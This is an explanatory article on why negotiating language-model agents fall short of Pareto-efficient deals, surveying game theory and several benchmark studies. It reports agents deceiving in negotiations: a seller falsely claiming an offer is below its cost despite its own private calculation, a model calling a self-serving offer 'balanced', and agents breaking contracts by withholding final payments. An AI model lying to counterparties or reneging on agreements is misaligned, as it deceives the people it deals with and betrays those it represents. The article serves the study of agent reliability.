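# How fabricated claims and greedy proposals keep negotiating language-model agents from efficient agreements

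## What an efficient agreement over a shared resource is

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that acts on someone's behalf. In a negotiation, it exchanges messages with other agents and makes, accepts or refuses offers. Researchers have had these agents bargain over prices, goods, radio bandwidth and computing power, and the resulting deals often leave value unused. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein (2025) offer one explanation in *Symbiotic Agents*, a paper on mobile networks. They argue that hallucinations and overly greedy behaviour can disrupt a negotiation between LLM agents, "shifting the NE [Nash equilibrium] away from Pareto efficiency".

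A Nash equilibrium (NE) is a set of strategies, one per party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. The claim is that false statements and excessive demands push the parties towards a deal that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other.

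### Where the claim comes from

In the networks that the claim describes, several companies share a base station. According to *Agoran* (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025), these tenants can be mobile operators, "virtual" operators that have no radio network of their own, service providers or industrial firms. In an example from *Symbiotic Agents*, one tenant tells its agent to minimise running costs, and the agent asks for a data rate of 10 megabits per second (Mbps). Another tenant wants the best possible quality, and its agent asks for 90 Mbps. The network operator's agent mediates and suggests 54 Mbps, which all agree to. This rate goes into a service-level agreement, and a controller allots radio capacity to match it.

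An earlier version of the claim was about selfishness alone. In *MAESTRO* (2024), Chatzistefanidis, Leone and Nikaein wrote that the equilibrium may drift from the theoretical optimum when agents are toxic or disagreeable, because such agents act more selfishly. They listed hallucination as a general weakness of language models but did not connect it to the equilibrium. The 2025 paper made that connection but did not test it separately. Its negotiation experiments compare agents that receive a calculated range for their bids with agents that do not, and nobody counted the false statements.

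The term "fabricated claim" covers both hallucinations and lies. A model hallucinates when it produces a statement without any basis, and it lies when it contradicts what its instructions told it, for instance by inventing a rival offer. A "greedy proposal" is an offer in which the proposer claims so much that the others get little or nothing beyond what they would have without a deal.

### A worked example with bandwidth and compute

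Suppose two tenants, A and B, share six units of bandwidth and six units of computing power. Utility is a number that measures how much an outcome is worth to a party. A streams video and gets a utility of 3 from each unit of bandwidth and 1 from each unit of computing power. B runs image recognition and gets 1 from each unit of bandwidth and 3 from each unit of computing power. If they fail to agree, each can rent capacity elsewhere that gives it a utility of 8. Negotiators call this fallback value the BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement.

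An equal split of both resources gives each tenant three units of each and a utility of 9 + 3 = 12, which is better than the fallback. Both can do better by trading. If A trades one unit of compute for one unit of B's bandwidth, each tenant loses 1 in utility and gains 3. After three such swaps, A holds all the bandwidth, B holds all the compute, and each has a utility of 18.

From there no swap helps both. A could still demand some of B's compute, but for each unit A gains only 1 and B loses 3. If A takes four units of compute on top of all the bandwidth, A has 22 and B has 6. This division is also Pareto-efficient. B has no bandwidth left to trade, so any gain for B must come out of A's share. The efficient frontier is the set of all Pareto-efficient outcomes. In this example it runs from 24 for A and nothing for B, through 18 each, to nothing for A and 24 for B.

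| Division | A | B | Joint value | Pareto-efficient? | Does each get at least 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 8 | 8 | 16 | No | Yes |
| Equal split of both resources | 12 | 12 | 24 | No | Yes |
| A all bandwidth, B all compute | 18 | 18 | 36 | Yes | Yes |
| A all bandwidth and three units of compute | 21 | 9 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| A all bandwidth and four units of compute | 22 | 6 | 28 | Yes | No |

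Joint value, the sum of all parties' utilities, can mislead. The 22–6 division has a higher joint value than the equal split, but B would do better to reject it. If the tenants could pay each other, B would buy back the four units of compute, which are worth 12 to B and only 4 to A, and the only efficient division of the resources would be the one with a joint value of 36. Without payments, a deal can be Pareto-efficient and still fall well short of the highest joint value.

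LLM agents already bargain over pairs of resources like these. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) includes the log of a negotiation over radio bandwidth and processor speed. One agent was told to save energy by using less bandwidth, and the other was told to minimise delay. At one point the delay agent proposed 40 MHz of bandwidth and a processor speed of 45 GHz, with a predicted delay of 3.91 milliseconds. The energy agent replied that this was more than the traffic needed and countered with 30 MHz at the same processor speed.

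### Agreement, equilibrium, efficiency and fairness

Agreement only means that the parties accepted the same terms. If B's agent accepts the 22–6 division, a count of closed deals will include it as a success, even though the deal leaves B worse off by 2.

Whether an outcome is an equilibrium depends on the bargaining rules. Suppose both tenants submit their demands simultaneously, and each gets their fallback of 8 if the demands together exceed the pool (an overdraw). The equal split is then a Nash equilibrium. If B's demand stays the same, A would drop from 12 to 8 by asking for more, since that overdraws the pool, and would also get less by asking for less. The 18–18 division is an equilibrium for the same reason. A standoff in which both demand everything is also an equilibrium, because neither can rise above 8 by backing down alone. The 22–6 division is not an equilibrium, because B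 can go from 6 to 8 by overdrawing on purpose.

Truthful and moderate parties can therefore get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium, so a wasteful deal is not in itself evidence of fabrication or greed. A hallucinated sentence changes what the other side believes about the payoffs, and so which strategy it picks, but it usually doesn't change the actual rules and payoffs, which determine the game's equilibria. The sentence in *Symbiotic Agents* makes sense, and experiments can test it, if it is read loosely as a claim about where the talks end up.

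Greed is also less directly linked to inefficiency than the claim suggests. If A demands all the bandwidth and three units of compute, B is left with 9, just above the fallback of 8. Most people would call that greedy, but B should still accept it if nothing better is on offer, and the result lies on the frontier. A greedy proposal like this moves value from B to A if B accepts, and destroys value if B refuses, because both then end up with 8.

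The agents at the base station negotiate over a single number, the data rate. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein give each tenant the utility function U(x) = −α(x − d)², where x is the agreed rate, d is the rate the tenant wanted and α measures how much the tenant minds a deviation. If one tenant wants 10 Mbps and the other wants 90, every rate between 10 and 90 is Pareto-efficient, because any change moves the rate closer to what one tenant wanted and further from what the other wanted. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein use an optimiser to pick one compromise, the rate that maximises a weighted sum of the tenants' and the mediator's utilities, and score the agents by their distance from it in Mbps. Agents that miss it by 10 Mbps may have treated one tenant badly, but their agreement is still Pareto-efficient if it lies between 10 and 90. A clean test of whether fabricated claims and greedy proposals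 prevent efficient agreements needs parties with at least two things to trade, or a real chance that the negotiation breaks down.

Fairness has no single definition, but one common measure is the Nash product, which multiplies the parties' gains over their fallbacks and so penalises lopsided deals. The product is 10 × 10 = 100 for the 18–18 division, 4 × 4 = 16 for the equal split and 13 × 1 = 13 for the 21–9 division. The 21–9 division therefore ranks below the equal split on this measure, even though its joint value is higher.

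LLM agents can also reach efficient deals that are unfair. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports on buyer and seller agents in 160 negotiation tasks. The study counts a deal as efficient if it falls within a small margin of the frontier, and as both fair and efficient if the product of the two sides' normalised utilities is also high enough. On the frontier, this means neither side gets less than about 28% of the value. Anthropic's Claude reached the frontier most often, in 21.2% of cases, but many of its deals were lopsided. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached it in only 14.5% of cases, but 8.1% of its cases ended in deals that were both fair and efficient, close to Claude's 8.5%.

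Delay can also reduce the value of a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, therefore reports efficiency both as the share of the possible surplus that the parties realised and as that share after a discount for every round they took.

### What private information costs

If A and B know each other's utilities, they can find the 18–18 division with simple arithmetic. Parties to a negotiation often do not know this about each other, and each has a reason to keep it that way. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that such private information can make full efficiency impossible even if everyone is perfectly rational. Their theorem concerns one seller, who owns a single indivisible object, and one buyer, who can pay for it with money. It holds under these conditions:

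- Each party knows what the object is worth to itself, but sees the other's value as an independent random draw from a known range in which any value is possible.
- The two ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile at all.
- Both parties are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about their average gain.
- Either party can stay out if it expects to lose by taking part.
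- No outsider subsidises the trade.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure, including free conversation over many rounds, has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. For any equilibrium of a bargaining game, there is an equivalent procedure in which both parties report their values honestly to a coordinator, so it is enough to show that no procedure of this kind achieves that outcome.

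The obstacle is that both sides can gain by lying. A seller may get a better price by overstating the object's value, and a buyer by understating it. To get truthful reports, a procedure has to leave each of them a premium, and the two premiums together exceed what the trade generates. The smallest subsidy that would cover the shortfall is the integral of F₁(t)(1 − F₂(t)) over the overlap of the two ranges, where F₁(t) is the probability that the seller's value is below t and 1 − F₂(t) is the probability that the buyer's value is above it. This subsidy is positive whenever the ranges overlap.

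Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out a case in which both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best achievable procedure completes a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game reaches this limit. Both parties name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with value v asks for ⅔v + ¼ and a buyer with value v offers ⅔v + 1/12. If the seller values the object at 0.5 and the buyer values it at 0.7, the seller asks for about 0.58, the buyer offers 0.55, and a worthwhile trade fails. It fails because both shaded their prices slightly, as rational parties would, even though neither made an outrageous demand or invented a fact. Across all pairs of values, 7/16 of the worthwhile trades fail, but these are the trades with the least to gain, so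 only about 16% of the total value is lost.

The result holds only under certain conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a case where the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is also possible if the parties are risk-averse enough or their wealth affects their preferences strongly enough.

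Initial ownership also affects whether an efficient agreement is possible. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the analysis to two different assets and finds that efficiency is possible if the assets are complements (worth more together than apart) and each party owns one. A party that already holds one of the assets will pay more for the other than the minimum its owner would accept. If one party owns both complements, efficiency is impossible. The pattern is reversed for substitutes, which are worth less together than apart. Many network tasks need both bandwidth and compute, so the initial allocation could determine whether the parties can reach an efficient deal.

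None of these theorems applies directly to A and B, who have no money to exchange and own no part of the pool beforehand. But private information raises the same difficulty in richer games. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips whose values were mostly private. Some of the players were "Bayesian" agents, programs written for this game that updated their beliefs about the other players after every accepted or rejected offer. Even they achieved only 74–80% of the highest total gain that would leave no player worse off than at the start. Private information is probably not the only reason, since each game allowed just nine proposals and the programs assumed their opponents never thought beyond the current offer.

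The fair standard for an LLM agent therefore depends on what it knows. In the two-agent games in *MAESTRO*, Chatzistefanidis and colleagues told each agent both its own goals and the other's, so private information can explain little of what went wrong there. When agents bargain with secret values, even fully rational parties would fall somewhat short of the frontier, and only the loss beyond that can be attributed to fabrication, greed or poor reasoning.

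## How close language-model agents come to efficient deals

In recent experiments, LLM agents almost always reached a deal but usually missed some of the attainable value. Estimates of the loss range from about 5% to about 70% of that value. The estimates vary partly because of differences between the agents, but also because studies use different games and measure efficiency differently.

### Four measures of efficiency

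The agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, is easy to calculate but doesn't distinguish good deals from bad ones. Researchers can also count the deals that lie on the efficient frontier, usually with a small tolerance because few deals land on it exactly. They can also divide the parties' combined gain by the largest combined gain possible, or count the deals that leave both parties at least as well off as their fallbacks would.

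The bandwidth example with tenants A and B shows how much these measures can differ. Each tenant has a fallback of 8 and the highest joint value is 36, so together they can gain at most 20 by making a deal. The table compares three sets of ten negotiations between them.

| Ten negotiations | Agreement rate | Deals on the frontier | Share of attainable gain | Deals that beat both fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
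| All end in the equal split (12–12) | 100% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| All end in the 22–6 division | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Five end in the 18–18 division, five without a deal | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The 22–6 divisions score best on three of the four measures, although B should have refused all of them. In the last row, the tenants capture all of the attainable gain whenever they agree, but they fail to agree half the time, so averaging over closed deals only would give 100% of the attainable gain instead of 50%.

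Measured efficiency also depends on the baseline. The equal split produces 24 of the possible 36 in joint value, or 67%, but only 40% of the possible gain over the fallbacks. Joint-value figures in the rest of this section measure gains over the fallbacks.

In *From Chats to Markets*, the parties can pay each other, so only deals with the highest joint value are on the frontier. The highest joint value is scaled to 1, and a deal must come within 0.05 of it to count as efficient, so a deal that realises 90% of the attainable value does not count.

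### How much value the deals leave unused

*From Chats to Markets* presents AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 tasks in which agents bargain over retail goods, meals, taxi rides and apartment rentals. The same model plays both buyer and seller. Some tasks have one buyer and one seller, and others have several of each. An agent knows its own price limit and how much it cares about terms such as delivery speed or lease length, but not the other side's limit or preferences. In each round it sends a message and a complete contract. A deal closes when both sides propose the same contract, and talks last at most 20 rounds.

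The price only moves money from one party to the other, so additional value must come from the other terms. If faster delivery is worth $5 to the buyer and costs the seller $2, including it creates $3, which the two can split by adjusting the price. The agents missed many trades of this kind. No model timed out in more than 8.2% of its negotiations, and talks averaged 3.2 to 6.6 rounds. But InternVL3-38B, the weakest model, realised just 57% of the attainable joint value in the deals it closed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the strongest, realised 67%. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the efficient frontier only about a fifth of the time.

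In the larger markets, some of the loss comes from agents choosing the wrong partner. Each deal in these markets is compared with the best possible deal between any buyer and any seller, so two agents can reach the best deal available to them as a pair and still fall short of that benchmark.

The loss is much smaller in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. In its main experiment, nine models bargained with copies of themselves in 2,160 negotiations. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, a buyer resells it for $60, and the two have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the attainable surplus, with failed talks counted as zero.

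The simplicity of this game probably explains much of the difference. The payment doesn't affect joint value, so the agents only have to get the quantity right, and at these prices the best quantity is the average demand. Small errors also reduce the surplus only slightly. If demand averages 80 units, an order of 74 still yields about 98% of the surplus under the study's profit formula. In AgenticPay, the agents have to settle several terms at once without knowing how much the other side cares about each.

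Qian and colleagues found a result in between with a chip-trading game they designed. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. If one player values blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, moving a blue chip from the first to the second in exchange for green chips creates a total gain of $0.70. The researchers recruited 216 people, paid them according to their gains, and then gave LLM agents the same starting positions. They calculated the highest possible total gain with a linear program that was given everyone's values.

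In the three-colour version, the LLM agents achieved 62% of this maximum and the human groups 59%. The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from May 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would compare with people.

### Deals that one side should have refused

Agents can reach agreement often and still make deals that harm one of the parties. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate catering contracts in plain English. A customer with a $200 budget wants regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup over eleven weeks. A caterer has to buy the ingredients, which can change in price, spoil or fail to arrive. The two negotiate prices, quantities and a payment schedule, and can add clauses about what happens if a delivery falls short.

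Each model negotiated with every model, including itself, in six environments with different levels of uncertainty. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 (98.1%) ended in a contract. Sajja and colleagues had a language model translate the contracts into numbers, checked the translations by hand, and calculated what each party could expect to earn if both honored the contract. In 15.1% of the contracts, at least one party could expect to do worse than with no deal.

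These contracts were concentrated in the most uncertain environments. With no uncertainty, all nine pairings of models reached contracts that on average benefited both sides, and some were on the frontier. In the hardest environment, the price of mozzarella was equally likely to be $1 or $3, as little as half of an order might arrive, and up to two units of each ingredient could spoil between deliveries. There, only three of the nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides. The agents also rarely added clauses for shortfalls, though such clauses could have made the contracts more valuable without making them less reliable.

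Bad deals seem to be common in AgenticPay too. *From Chats to Markets* also reports the average share of attainable value when failed talks and deals worse than a party's fallback count as zero. Under this scoring, InternVL3-38B drops from 57% to 29% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 67% to 54%. Timeouts are too rare to explain drops of this size, so a good part of the closed deals must have left a party worse off than walking away.

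All these figures assume that the parties do what they agreed to. Sajja and colleagues tested this assumption separately by giving agents 180 ready-made contracts and a partner that kept to the contract as long as they did. The agents broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically because it withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. Telling agents not to break contracts, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced the rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned less.

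### What a better negotiator could have achieved

The frontier is a demanding standard because finding it usually requires knowing both parties' utilities. Three of the four studies therefore also include a negotiator that faces the same private information as the LLM agents.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, this negotiator plays a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each party plays its best response to the other's strategy, given its beliefs, and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability as offers come in. Such parties always reach a deal, in 1.25 rounds on average, and realise practically all of the surplus. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because trade is worthwhile at either level of demand.

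The LLM agents took 2.98 rounds on average. To account for this delay, the researchers multiplied each party's profit by its own discount factor, between 0.4 and 0.9, for every round after the first. A party with a factor of 0.7 keeps 49% of its profit if the deal closes in the third round. After this discount, the LLM agents realised 66.2% of the attainable surplus, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. The loss from delay is an assumption of the experiment, since a round between LLM agents takes seconds. The researchers call the discounted figure a stress test.

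Some of the extra rounds come from weak opening offers. In equilibrium, a seller who moves first makes an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer counters, so the seller learns the buyer's demand from the response. The LLM sellers instead opened with 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two possible demand levels.

The gap is smaller in the chip game. LLM agents reached 62% of the maximum in the three-colour version, compared with 74–80% for the Bayesian programs of Qian and colleagues.

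Sajja and colleagues compared their agents with a much cruder negotiator. It starts with an ambitious target for its own utility and lowers the target towards its fallback as the deadline approaches. At turn t of T, the target is

fallback + (opening target − fallback) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/5)).

The negotiator accepts any offer that meets its current target, which has come down 87% of the way by the midpoint of the talks. Otherwise, it makes small random changes to the other side's last offer and proposes a result that meets the target. It doesn't try to estimate the other side's preferences. The caterer's version estimates costs from average ingredient prices and ignores spoilage.

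This simple rule tended to produce better contracts than the LLM agents did, and the gap widened as uncertainty increased. But the comparison favours the rule, because Sajja and colleagues ran it many times with different fallback values and kept only the best of the reliable contracts, while each result for the LLM agents is an average of three negotiations. An average run of the rule might not beat the LLM agents. The experiment does show that even negotiators with private information could reach contracts good for both sides in the hardest environment.

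AgenticPay has no benchmark for what a rational negotiator with the same information as the agents could achieve, so it is unknown how much of the 33–43% of value missing from its closed deals such a negotiator could have recovered.

### Whether stronger models do better

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* provides the clearest evidence on model strength, comparing three tiers of models from three companies. The flagship tier is GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max; the middle tier is GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B; and the baseline tier is GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B.

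| Negotiators | Average rounds | Surplus before delay | Surplus after delay | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Mid-tier models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Flagship models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | – |

Stronger models found better quantities but took longer, and their advantage disappeared once the surplus was discounted for delay. Qwen3-Max realised 98.7% of the surplus before the discount but 50.8% after it, the lowest of the nine models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker but faster model, had the highest discounted share at 79.3%.

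Model strength made a bigger difference to loss-making deals, in which a party accepts terms with a negative expected profit. Nearly all of these involved GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its negotiations) or Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), the only two models that don't reason step by step before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason first, had a rate of 2.9%. The two models without reasoning are also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general progress.

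Strong models can still accept bad deals. Sajja and colleagues tested models newer than any of these flagships, and 15.1% of the contracts left someone worse off. Their task was harder, because the catering agents had to work out what a contract was worth from eleven weeks of uncertain prices and deliveries, whereas the supply-chain agents had a formula for their profit. They didn't test weaker models, so their results can't show whether stronger models do better in this setting.

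In AgenticPay, the three proprietary models beat the two open-weight ones, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and InternVL3-38B, but the order of those three depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the frontier most often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview realised the most value on average. The benchmark's overall score also rewards even splits and quick deals. *From Chats to Markets* reports overall scores of 42.3 out of 100 for Gemini, 35.6 for GPT-5.4 and 34.8 for Claude. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

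The chip game adds little evidence about how close agents come to efficient deals. GPT-4o did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Qian and colleagues also tried two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

### Why the shortfall does not reveal its cause

The four studies show that LLM agents fall short of efficient deals and roughly by how much, but they do not by themselves show why. Establishing that fabricated claims or greedy proposals are responsible would require an experiment that varies them while keeping everything else the same, and none of the four studies did this.

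Several results in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* point to more ordinary mistakes. Poorly chosen terms in deals that were profitable for both sides accounted for 63% of the surplus lost before any discount, failed talks for 24%, and loss-making deals for 12%. The researchers also ran 2,160 negotiations in which agents could exchange only numerical offers. The main patterns persisted, although these agents couldn't invent a rival bid or a false cost. They could still mislead through their offers, for instance if a buyer with high demand ordered as little as one with low demand would.

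AgenticPay agents write down a private estimate of the other side's price limit and strategy before each message. In *From Chats to Markets*, removing this step lowered Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct's overall score from 30.9 to 27.4 in the simpler tasks and from 23.2 to 17.5 in the larger markets. Withholding the product images also lowered the score. Agents evidently lose value when they misjudge the product or the other side, even if nobody lies or asks for too much.

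Sajja and colleagues found that agents sometimes passed over a workable offer and later settled for a worse one. Depending on the model, customer agents did this in up to 27.8% of contracts and caterer agents in 13.7% to 31.5%. An agent might do this because it is greedy and holds out for more, or because it can't tell which of two contracts is better.

In the chip game, the Bayesian programs achieved the largest total gains, even though they made highly self-interested proposals that the other players often rejected. The LLM agents made cautious offers that other LLM agents usually accepted, but they left more value unused. These results seem to contradict the idea that greed wastes value. However, the programs also used each rejection to learn about the other players' values, so their success may have come from better inference rather than larger demands.

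## How fabricated claims lead to worse deals

A false statement lowers the value of a deal only if somebody acts on it. In the bandwidth example, tenants A and B could each reach a utility of 18. A false claim can hide the trade that gives them both 18, make an acceptable offer look impossible, promise capacity that doesn't exist, or lead an agent to misjudge its own gain. Researchers have recorded all four problems with LLM agents. But the best experiment so far suggests that permission to lie explains little of the value agents lose.

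### Lies, hallucinations and arithmetic errors

Besides lying and hallucinating, an agent can make an arithmetic error, where it starts with the right numbers but calculates the wrong result. Each of these failures needs a different remedy. Telling an agent to be honest might reduce lying, but it won't improve its arithmetic.

The message alone is rarely enough to tell which failure has occurred. "This offer is below my cost" could be any of the three. Researchers therefore set the true values themselves and have each agent write down its reasoning where the other side can't see it. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, a platform called NegotiationArena. Its agents put their reasoning, message and proposed trade in separate fields, and the program hid the reasoning from the other side. A false message is probably a lie if the private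 reasoning is correct, and probably a mistake if the reasoning contains the same false figure.

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) give an example. A seller run by Claude Sonnet 5 had an item that cost it 22.4, and a buyer run by GPT-5.1 valued the item at 26.6. Each knew only its own figure. They had six messages, and the last had to be an acceptance or a rejection.

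The buyer opened at 23.3 and the seller asked for 45. The buyer then offered 25. The seller worked out in its private reasoning that 25 would give it a profit of 2.6, but decided to push for more. It told the buyer that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. The buyer inferred that the cost was probably a little above 25 and raised its offer to 26, which would have given the seller 3.6 and the buyer 0.6. No further offer was possible, but the seller said 26 was also below its cost and rejected it, so both got nothing.

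The seller's claim about 25 contradicted both the cost in its prompt and its own calculation, so it fits the definition of a lie. But Erdogan and colleagues don't claim that the model intended to deceive, or that the false claim caused the buyer to offer more. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what produced its message.

### False claims about limits and priorities

The seller's claim concerned its limit, the worst price it could accept. Lying about a limit can benefit the liar. Suppose A's agent claims that A can get a utility of 20 by renting capacity elsewhere, when the true figure is 8. B might respond by offering A all the bandwidth and two units of compute. A would get 20 and B 12, which is worse for B than the 18–18 division but still Pareto-efficient. If B's agent also claims a fallback of 20, no division can satisfy both, so the talks fail and each tenant gets 8.

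A false claim about priorities can instead hide a trade that would benefit both tenants. Suppose A's agent says that compute is A's priority too, worth 3 a unit, and that bandwidth is worth only 1. If B believes this, B will think that swapping one unit of A's compute for one unit of B's bandwidth would leave A 2 worse off, so B has no reason to suggest it. The tenants split both resources evenly, and each gets 12 instead of 18.

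A also has a motive for this lie. Starting from the even split, A could offer two units of compute for B's three units of bandwidth and present this as a sacrifice. If B agreed, A would get 19 and B would get 15. The lie lowers the total value if it makes the tenants overlook the trade. Otherwise, it mostly shifts value to A.

Erdogan and colleagues studied a trading game with much the same structure. Two agents each start with plenty of the resource that the other values more. Ten models played against copies of themselves in 90 markets under each of three information conditions. In the "least" condition, an agent knows only its own values. In the "coarse" condition, it also knows which resource the other side prefers. In the "full" condition, it knows the other side's exact values. The researchers supplied this information in the prompt, so it was always true.

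| Model | Share of attainable gain, coarse information | Share of attainable gain, full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

An agent that already knows the other side's ranking is hard to mislead about it. In the coarse condition, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 left 2–3% of the gain unused, but Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna left 28–31%. With full information, all four models still left 9–21% unused. Lies about what the other side wants can hardly explain these losses.

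For GPT-6 Sol, part of the explanation seems to be that it used the exact values to demand more. In markets where the second agent could gain more at the other's expense, counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but reduced the total gain rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation.

An agent can also correct its partner's false claim if it has enough information. In one negotiation, GPT-5.1 claimed that no beneficial trade existed. Gemini challenged the claim and secured a trade with the highest possible total gain. In another, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" even though the offer raised GPT-5.1's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. Its partner knew both sides' values and objected, and they settled on a more even deal.

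Messages between agents also seem to carry much useful information. When Erdogan and colleagues extended conversations from two to twelve messages, GPT-5.1 agents that knew only their own values gained 30.6 percentage points in efficiency, compared with 2.8 points for those with full information. Eight of the ten models benefited more from longer talks when they had the least information. The comparison used only six markets, and some of the gains may have come from the extra offers that longer talks allow. Still, longer talks would probably have helped less if agents mostly misled each other.

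### Deals that cannot be carried out

A false claim about supply can lead agents to agree to share more than the pool holds. Suppose one agent says there are eight units of compute when there are only six. The tenants might agree that A gets all the bandwidth and two units of compute, worth 20 to A, and B gets six units of compute, worth 18 to B. If the operator cuts both compute shares by a quarter to fit the real supply, A gets 19.5 and B only 13.5. If the whole agreement lapses, each falls back to 8.

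Understating supply also wastes value, but the loss is harder to notice. If the agents believe there are only four units of compute, they might give all four to B and all the bandwidth to A. Both can receive what they agreed to, but two units of compute that would have been worth 6 to B go unused.

Bianchi and colleagues observed a similar mistake in 2024. In one game, GPT-3.5 started with $100 and had to agree with Claude 2.1 on how to split it. GPT-3.5 proposed giving Claude $30 in exchange for $10. Claude had no money, but it accepted and called the trade fair in its private reasoning. It seems to have hallucinated that it had $10 to give.

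In another game, GPT-4 offered an even split, and GPT-3.5 responded with an impossible exchange. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice, but made its own offer worse while doing so and ended up giving away most of its money. These models are now several generations old, so the two games show how such a loss can happen but are weak evidence of how often it happens today.

More recent evidence comes from *PieArena*, a benchmark by Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) that adapts negotiation exercises from business school courses. One exercise has no acceptable deal because the buyer wants to use a site without restrictions and the seller will sell only if its current use continues. Their price limits overlap, so an agent that ignores the other terms can easily accept a deal anyway.

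Of 232 models that ran reliably, 83 failed to walk away in at least one of six trials. Zhu and colleagues used these trials to screen out models that weren't competent enough for the main experiments, and the pool included almost any chat model available through one online service. We can therefore learn little about the strongest models from this result.

### Mistakes about one's own gain

An agent can also misjudge an offer without being misled. In the 22–6 division, B gets two units of compute, worth 6. If B's agent miscalculates their value as 9, it will accept, leaving B with less than its fallback of 8. In the 21–9 division, B gets three units of compute, worth 9. If the agent miscalculates their value as 6, it will refuse, and both tenants will get 8. Only the refusal is inefficient, because the 22–6 division lies on the frontier even though it hurts B.

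In the bargaining experiments of Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept 13 deals that would have left it worse off than making no deal. Eight came from the 90 negotiations in which the agents knew only their own values, and five came from the 90 in which they also knew whether a profitable price existed. None came from the 90 with full information. A safeguard blocked all 13 deals, so both sides got nothing.

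Most of these mistakes weren't simple arithmetic errors. In one negotiation, the seller's cost was 35 and the buyer valued the item at 41.4. The seller asked for 55, and the buyer replied, "Deal, I accept $55." In its private reasoning, the buyer first called the deal profitable, then corrected itself, calculated a loss of 13.6 and recommended rejecting the offer.

The same contradiction between reasoning and action appeared in 11 of the 13 cases. In the other two, the model wrongly concluded that the offer was profitable. A calculator might have prevented those two errors, but in the other 11 cases the agent needed something to stop it from acting against its own conclusion. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, so they might make fewer of these mistakes at a higher setting.

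Zhu and colleagues measured how accurately models computed payoffs in exercises where the payoff depends on several contract terms. GPT-5.2 was accurate 100% of the time and GPT-5 99.6%, compared with 15.3% for Grok 3 and 5.4% for GPT-4.1. Yet only about 3% of GPT-4.1's deals in these exercises were worth less than its fallback. An agent can get the exact payoff wrong and still recognise that an offer is better than its fallback. Inaccurate models may lose more by overlooking better combinations of terms than by accepting terrible deals.

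### Lies often move value without destroying it

Whether a successful lie reduces efficiency depends on what the parties are negotiating. If the only issue is price, any completed deal that benefits both sides is Pareto-efficient, and a lie can reduce the total gain only by preventing a deal. The same is often true of data rates. Suppose one tenant wants 10 Mbps and another wants 70 but claims to want 90. If they settle on 54 Mbps, the lie may have raised the rate, but the deal is still efficient because 54 is between the rates they really want.

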